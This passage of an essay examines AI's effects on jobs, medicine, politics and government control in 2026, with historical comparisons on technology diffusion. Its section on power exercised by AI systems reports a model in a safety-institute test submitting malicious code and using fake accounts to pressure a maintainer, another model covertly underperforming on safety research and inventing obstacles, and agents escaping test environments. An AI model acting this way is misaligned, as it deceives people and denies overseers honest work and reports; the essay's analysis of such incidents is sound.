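Most firms haven't reorganised yet. In Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Adam Blandin says many of today's gains probably come from using AI within existing ways of working. He compares this with the first electrified factories, which kept their old drive shafts. Some workplaces do seem to have started changing. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports a Gallup survey in which 27% of employees at firms using AI said their workplace had seen significant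 disruption in the past year, compared with 12% elsewhere.

### Jobs, pay and revenue

The most careful study of chatbots' effect on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly affect, including accounting, teaching and programming. Users said they saved about 3% of their time. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The study covers the period before AI agents became widely useful, so it isn't evidence about the past two years.

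More recent surveys of American firms have also found little change. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. But executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

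National totals can hide losses among particular groups, as they did for the handloom weavers. Carollo and colleagues see evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. But in the industry data, Highfill and Samuels found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. It is too early to say which pattern will last.

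Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month in total. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count omits jobs lost when firms don't replace people who leave. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its earlier trend. Many of those construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers will get them.

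Call centres show a clearer decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who moved to another job stayed in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, however, the industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

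AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Still, $100 billion equals only about 0.3% of American output, and much of the revenue comes from customers abroad.

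It is also less than users appear to gain. American employers spend roughly $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If AI saves 2.1% of working hours, the tracker's estimate for August, and those hours are worth average pay, it saves about $340 billion a year in the United States alone. On that rough calculation, the two companies receive well under a third of the value, and employers and workers keep the rest. Competition between several good models helps explain why, much as competition passed most of the gains from cotton machinery on to customers.

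### Diagnosis and prescribing

Medicine is a good example of how far capability can outrun use. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science comparing its AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, as they would with a patient whose illness was unknown. Microsoft's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), gives these results:

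| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians in the first comparison had reference materials. The emergency cases matter more for everyday care, because few patients have an illness unusual enough to appear in a medical journal. The test leaves out much of a doctor's job. A simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms or refuse a blood test, and generalists would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. But a lead of more than 30 points on ordinary cases is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

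Earlier the same month, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

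The stages need not take long. A service with 50 new patients a week would complete the first in two weeks and the second in ten. The effect is small because the permission covers only listed drugs and applies in one state.

A good reason to keep the list short is that small trials can miss rare but dangerous mistakes. If an AI system makes such a mistake with one patient in 1,000, a trial of 500 patients has about a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.999^500). That risk is acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but a regulator who wanted to let AI treat chest pain would need many thousands of patients and several years of results.

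Doctors use AI much more freely where they keep the final decision. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026, slightly more than businesses in general. Bick and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with an AI diagnostic tool roughly doubled the number of scans they read each month, while patients' death rates did not change. These radiologists needed no new law to use the tool, because a licensed person was still responsible for each report.

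Replacing doctors with machines requires changing the rules on who may prescribe, who pays and whom a patient can sue. Legislators, insurers and professional bodies control those rules, and each can delay the change even while accepting that the machines are better at diagnosis. Such delays are often sensible, but in the meantime some patients will receive a wrong diagnosis that an available system could have corrected.

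### Companies, investors and voters

AI has made its owners richer, and their companies are now important enough that governments consult them. Whether that amounts to political power depends on whether the companies can get their way when others resist.

Investors have influence because AI companies must spend enormous sums on data centres before the centres earn anything. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a November Reuters report on a Bank of England warning. Lenders who lost confidence could slow the industry faster than most regulators. OpenAI's history also suggests that money and skilled staff can outweigh formal authority. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which legally controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest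 investor, and Altman was back within five days.

The AI industry's political spending had less effect in the elections of November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. In 2025, investors and executives had launched a campaign group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well. It also thought that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the overall result does not show whether voters support the technology.

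It was not simply a defeat for AI companies either, because Anthropic had given $20 million to one of the groups that favoured regulation. Companies can also influence laws without winning elections. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected. A company that understands the technology better than most legislators can shape the first draft of a law, but Anthropic lost some control over this draft once it became public.

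The new Congress takes office in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects it to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Any new law would still need President Trump's signature.

### Governments' hold over AI companies

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI had found. They say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. On 5 December they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings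 and were adding safeguards to stop people using their models to develop new attacks.

The NSA used to know more than private researchers. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a cipher discovered a powerful way to break codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew of it and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM did so until outside academics published the method about fifteen years later. In 2026, the companies made the discoveries and told the government. They have complied with part of the request, but they still choose what to study.

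Secrecy may not last as long this time, because other laboratories could train models that find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this argument against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), although she also wants researchers to disclose their findings carefully. If she is right, neither the companies nor the NSA can rely on keeping this advantage for fifteen years.

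Companies find it harder to refuse a government's orders than its requests. In June, an order from the American government took effect immediately, and Anthropic then disabled two of its models worldwide. Governments can stop a company from offering a product more easily than they can direct its research, because officials can see whether a model is on sale.

The European Union has gained similar powers over models that companies offer there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. It might be able to pay that, but losing its European customers would be much worse.

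Nobody yet knows how the Commission will use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If the courts agree, the Commission could regulate what companies sell but would have much less control over the experiments in which a dangerous model might first appear.

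### Power exercised by AI systems

In all these disputes, people and organisations hold the power. An AI system that prescribes an acne cream in Utah makes a decision that affects a patient, but the state gave it that authority and can withdraw it, and the system's owner collects the fee. People and organisations also hold the power when an AI agent writes most of a company's code or persuades a voter on behalf of whoever pays for it.

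An AI system exercises power in a stronger sense when it brings about something that the people in charge did not want. The clearest recent case occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. The model also created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute says that no harm resulted.

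The model could write the code but needed a person's permission to add it to the project, and it tried to get that permission by deception. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that limits outside an AI system hold back its power. It also shows that a capable system may try to get around such limits without being told to. The testers had given the model access to the internet and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so ordinary users would have had a more restricted version. When the institute repeated the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

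A system can also affect the outcome by doing its work badly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model did not tell users it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases.

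A clerk who quietly neglects certain files has some power over an office without owning any of it, and the office can take that power back once a manager notices. OpenAI noticed because its staff compared the model's results on similar tasks. A business that uses AI for work nobody else checks would have no such comparison, so it would not notice if it lost some control over that work.

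## Where the comparison with earlier technologies may fail

Factories, offices and governments took decades to absorb steam, electricity and computers, and AI's modest effect on national productivity so far fits that pattern. But these technologies are a small sample, and AI may differ from all of them. Economists have measured how quickly many other technologies spread, which gives us more past cases on which to base predictions.

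### How quickly inventions reach other countries

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

A technology can arrive in a country long before many people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of a country's telephone lines over time, relative to the size of its economy, the curve typically rises steeply and then flattens. If telephones reached a second country 30 years later, its curve lies 30 years to the right, and this shift is the adoption lag. If that country also always has half as many telephones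 for the size of its economy, its curve lies lower, and the vertical gap is the difference in intensity of use.

The average lag in adopting a technology was 42 years. It shrank over time, and faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries used technologies grew, and on average non-Western countries used them about 47% as intensively as Western ones. In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in other countries, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. In Comin and Mestieri's model, technology accounts for about three quarters of this increase, mainly through late arrival in the nineteenth century and less intensive use in the twentieth, but the model doesn't explain why use remained less intensive.

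Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended these estimates to 31 technologies in 2026.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

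The newest figures need careful interpretation. Only 57% of country-technology pairs gave usable estimates, and the data for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. As a result, developing countries appear to use 4G 35% more intensively than rich ones. Internet use in developing countries was only about 44% as intensive as in rich ones.

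In these data, the lag falls by about 1.1% with each later year of invention. Extending that trend gives a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022, while the trend for inventions since 1990 alone gives about a year and a half. Chatbots spread faster than either estimate. Fink and colleagues report that more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic came from the United States at launch, but only about 25% a month later.

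Judging by earlier technologies, we should expect AI to reach nearly every country quickly, as it already has, and poorer countries to use much less of it. A gap may also open between rich countries, since American workers already use AI much more than German workers do. But we can't infer from an adoption lag when a technology will transform the country that invented it. Electricity reached American customers in 1882, but most American factories gained little from it until the 1920s.

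### Speed limits from laboratory to workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest argument that AI will also take decades. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title list a separate speed limit for each stage between a new method and its effect on society.

Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks for decades. The essay cites a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in the fields that publish most.

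Turning a method into a product takes longer still when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, where losing a game hurt no one. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. Because a car's mistakes can kill people, they had to expand their road tests cautiously, and the loop took more than two decades.

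Adoption depends on safety, habits and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old, partly because officials can check a simple formula more easily than a complex model.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that better AI can't remove many of these limits because they lie outside the AI system. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs are well known. Some knowledge also comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and the paper argues that societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

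Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for AI to keep improving. Many readers found it more convincing when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't count against the argument. Evidence against it would have to show hospitals, firms and ministries changing faster than such institutions did in the past.

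### Alexander's reply and the authors' response

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters, because the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. His example is doctors, who started using ChatGPT while hospitals were still discussing prediction software. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

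Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) cites a very different survey, in which the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The two surveys presumably counted different things, and neither shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

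Alexander also thinks that three groups matter far more than the average firm: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert users and face little regulation, so almost nothing stops them from immediately using each new model to build the next. A vastly more capable system could then help them overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover one of Alexander's three groups.

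He is less convincing about self-driving cars. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the machines may be slow to learn only because they need so much data, and future AI may need less. That is a good answer to the claim that learning must be slow, but it doesn't show that safety could be proven quickly. A teenager who drives badly endangers the people near one car, while a flaw in widely used software could appear in a million cars on the same day, so a regulator would still want a great deal of evidence before approving it.

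Other critics object to comparing AI with electricity at all. They argue that earlier tools helped people act on their decisions, while AI can make some of the decisions itself. They see slow adoption by institutions as evidence about the institutions, not about AI. They also distrust the way Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people assisted by AI. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted chess for teams of one human and one computer, and for some years such teams beat computers playing alone. Eventually the programs became so strong that the human added nothing. If the same happened in other work, people with AI would still win every comparison, but the people would contribute very little.

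Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but doubt that much other work resembles it. In their September response, they also argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

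The most important disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Alexander considers it decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it in their essay because they think that even a self-improving system would meet the same external limits, but they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such improvement happens. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two camps wrote together in November 2025, describes much the same disagreement. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply around the time that AI automates AI research.

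### Horses and workers

Steam engines took over some tasks and created others, so workers eventually found new jobs. Railways also increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century, because horses carried goods to and from the station. Then engines became small enough to replace horses on roads and in fields. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million in about 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that machines might replace human workers in the same way.

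Simon's principle of comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Horses lost their work even though there was always some job at which a horse was least inferior to a lorry, because the job also had to pay for the horse's feed. If a lorry can do a horse's daily work for 60 cents, nobody will pay more than 60 cents to hire the horse for the day, and an owner who spends a dollar a day on feed will sell it. Similarly, if AI can do an hour's bookkeeping for $2, a bookkeeper can't charge much more than that for identical work.

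People have protections that horses lacked. They own property, they vote, and they sometimes pay extra to deal with another person. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to turn into specifying what AI should do and checking that it does. They also point out that lorry drivers do much more than drive. Drivers inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold and deal with paperwork, so a self-driving lorry would replace only part of the job.

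Because of that last point, workers are protected from machines that do one thing well, but not from machines that can do nearly everything in the job. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might one day automate every task people do today, but reply that people will move on to new tasks. That was a safe prediction with earlier machines, because a power loom could not learn the new jobs that railways created, but a general-purpose AI system might learn the new tasks too. So far, employment figures show little sign of general replacement, and replacement can be slow. Even horses took about 45 years to disappear from American farms and streets.

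### The bottleneck formula

AI could also change the pace of invention. How much it does so depends on the steps it can't speed up. If a share s of the work on a project becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − s)

A project that used to take 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − s) days.

| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up |
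|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

If AI makes a share s of a project k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k). Making 90% of a project ten times faster therefore makes the whole project only about 5.3 times faster. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from running partly in parallel.

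The formula supports sceptics in much of the economy. If a new drug takes 12 years and finding the molecule takes four of them, an AI system that found molecules instantly would make the process only 1.5 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes on trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients.

But the formula also gives a reason not to judge too early. Automating the first 90% of the work makes it ten times faster, and automating the next 9% makes it ten times faster again. Someone who saw the pace only double after AI took over half of a research project might wrongly conclude that full automation would also be a modest change.

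In real projects, speeding up one step can also change how long another takes. Researchers with very good simulations may run fewer experiments, which shortens a step that AI did not seem to affect. But faster drafting can lengthen the checking, as Frey's lawyers found.

AI research also has bottlenecks, because companies need chips and time to train and test each model. Suppose the first generation of a model takes 12 months to build, and each generation helps its developers build the next in 80% of the time. Without bottlenecks, infinitely many generations would fit into five years (12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months). But if training and testing always take at least three months, the acceleration stops at the eighth generation. New models then appear four times as often as at the start, which is a large increase but not an explosion. If each generation instead takes 20% longer than the last because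 models get harder to improve, progress slows down even with AI's help.

### AI that works on AI

Companies' own accounts strongly suggest that AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people writing all the code in 2021, chatbots supplying short snippets from 2023, and agents editing whole files from 2025. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in *Import AI 455* that he now believed "AI research will be end-to-end automated", and called this a reluctant view. His company would benefit if investors agreed with him, but he has seen far more of the work than most outsiders.

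According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

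About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% took no time and nothing else changed, coding would be only about 14% faster (1/0.88). AI must also have shortened the work on many of the changes that needed a person, so the true gain is probably larger, but people remained a bottleneck.

A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements sound different but are compatible, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and ordinary coding assistants already do some of that. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without accelerating progress,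 particularly if each improvement is harder to find than the last. A company might also release models more often without any of them being a bigger advance.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, draws a much more dramatic conclusion from the evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a lot. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. That is a lot of weight to place on one estimate, especially when Google DeepMind had just reported no such effect on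 its own progress. But companies may differ, and by the bottleneck formula we would expect to see a small acceleration now whether a large one was coming soon or never came.

### The forecasters' record

Recent forecasting results give some reason to take early dates seriously. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most people, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

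Most of these forecasts concerned test scores and sales. Predicting what a technology will do to society is harder, even for people who predict the technology well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

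Forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Simon expected a computer chess champion thirty years too soon, while Todd's superforecasters underestimated progress. We therefore can't correct a forecast about 2027 simply by assuming it errs in the same direction as the last ones. Still, Todd's results show that extreme caution about capability has worked poorly lately, and that anyone who dismisses the AI Futures Project's dates needs a better reason than that they sound absurd.

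### Machines that reorganise the workplace

Paul David thought that American factories electrified slowly partly because few engineers knew how to design an electric factory. AI could help relieve this kind of shortage, which a dynamo could not. It can already show new users how to use it, rewrite old software and draft new procedures, and every firm can consult it at once. In Ding's terms, a country might get thousands of competent engineers without waiting for its universities to train them.

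Developers can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption without waiting for users to learn anything. ChatGPT's thinking models are a small example. People ignored them when they had to pick a model from a menu, but use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably treat this as a success for product design.

Larger changes still need people. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they also work directly with farmers on advice about pesticides. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI system can't simply read it. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that the steps AI speeds up are often not the ones causing delay, because earlier computers already dealt with the delays in those steps. In law, both sides may just use AI to file more motions, which brings neither closer to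 winning.

Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to reorganise its appointments. Designing the system and writing the software takes six months, training the staff takes three, and getting agreement from doctors, unions and insurers takes nine. If AI does the design and software instantly, the project still takes a year. If it also makes training unnecessary, the project takes nine months, half the original time. Those nine months are spent seeking agreement from people who may have good reasons to refuse.

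New organisations can avoid some of this delay, since they have no old routines to defend. Most North Carolina cotton mills that opened after 1915 used electricity from the start, and a new firm built around AI could grow at the expense of older rivals. This seems the most plausible way for AI to spread faster than electricity did, because software firms can start in weeks, while a cotton mill needed a building. This route would work much less well for hospitals, power companies and banks, which need licences before they can open.

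### How people could lose power gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence without a machine seizing control, the event that most warnings about AI and power involve. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do the work, governments and companies depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

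Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 in revenue from people's wages. A general strike or a collapse in employment would ruin it, so it has to care about both. If AI does most of the work and the government raises that £80 from a few companies' profits instead, it would lose little revenue in a strike but would have reason to fear those companies' threats to move abroad. This change could happen without any official or company breaking the law.

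Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, where machines could produce more and more of what people read and watch. They also think the losses would reinforce one another. For example, companies that needed fewer workers could spend more on lobbying, and new laws could then make it easier to do without workers.

Oil-dependent countries offer a partial precedent, since some of their rulers have been able to ignore citizens whose taxes they did not need. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also have great political influence because they vote, even though they do little paid work. Laws and elections, like dependence on labour, can therefore keep governments responsive, as long as people with power continue to respect them. Nobody has tested this in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

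This danger doesn't require AI to spread quickly. A slow change might be harder to resist, because no single step would seem important enough to oppose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe part of the mechanism when they warn that if a person must approve every decision an AI system makes, the person tends to approve them without real review, or the firm loses to a rival that skips the check. They favor audits, monitoring and systems that stop automatically when something goes wrong, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Such controls could keep an AI system within its owner's instructions, but they wouldn't protect people the owner no longer needed.

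### Choosing the history

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson has criticised the selective use of history in this debate, and the choice of cases does matter. Electricity suggests a wait of forty years, but covid vaccines suggest a much shorter one. Britain authorised a vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by the end of 2021 more than half the world's people had received at least one dose. Researchers had been working on the underlying method for decades, but regulators, factories and hospitals all moved far faster than usual because governments were frightened and paid for speed. A government that believed it was losing an AI race might do the same.

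Steam, electricity, computers and the internet all took a long time to show their full effects. With four cases out of four, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83%, that the next technology will too. But the rule works only if the next case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. The two sides dispute whether AI does, and none of the four earlier technologies could do research or write its own instructions.

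*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that the dispute is more about how history works than about the technology. It places a heavy burden of proof on people who say that AI is bound to transform society. It also warns that this belief has consequences, because companies and governments that think a transformation is certain will race to get there first. Predictions of slow change can also influence events if they persuade governments to delay preparing. Neither effect shows which prediction is right, but both are reasons to distrust the word "inevitable".

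The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think machines are the wrong comparison altogether. In a 2023 essay for The Economist, they compared large language models with markets and bureaucracies, which are also vast, impersonal systems that nobody fully understands or controls. A price sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know, a government form reduces a person's life to a few boxes, and a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell develops the idea and contrasts it with both AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

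For questions of power, comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies is more useful than comparing it with the steam engine. Officials who designed a census or a tax form decided which facts about people would count, and those people had to live with the categories. Whoever trains a widely used model makes similar choices about what it will summarise, recommend or leave out. The comparison also fits Simon's view of organisations and markets as distributed computers. It is much less useful for questions of timing, since markets and bureaucracies grew over centuries and have no date of invention from which to measure a lag. They have also always relied on people who could work slowly, leak a document or refuse an order. A bureaucracy staffed by AI agents would have fewer such people.
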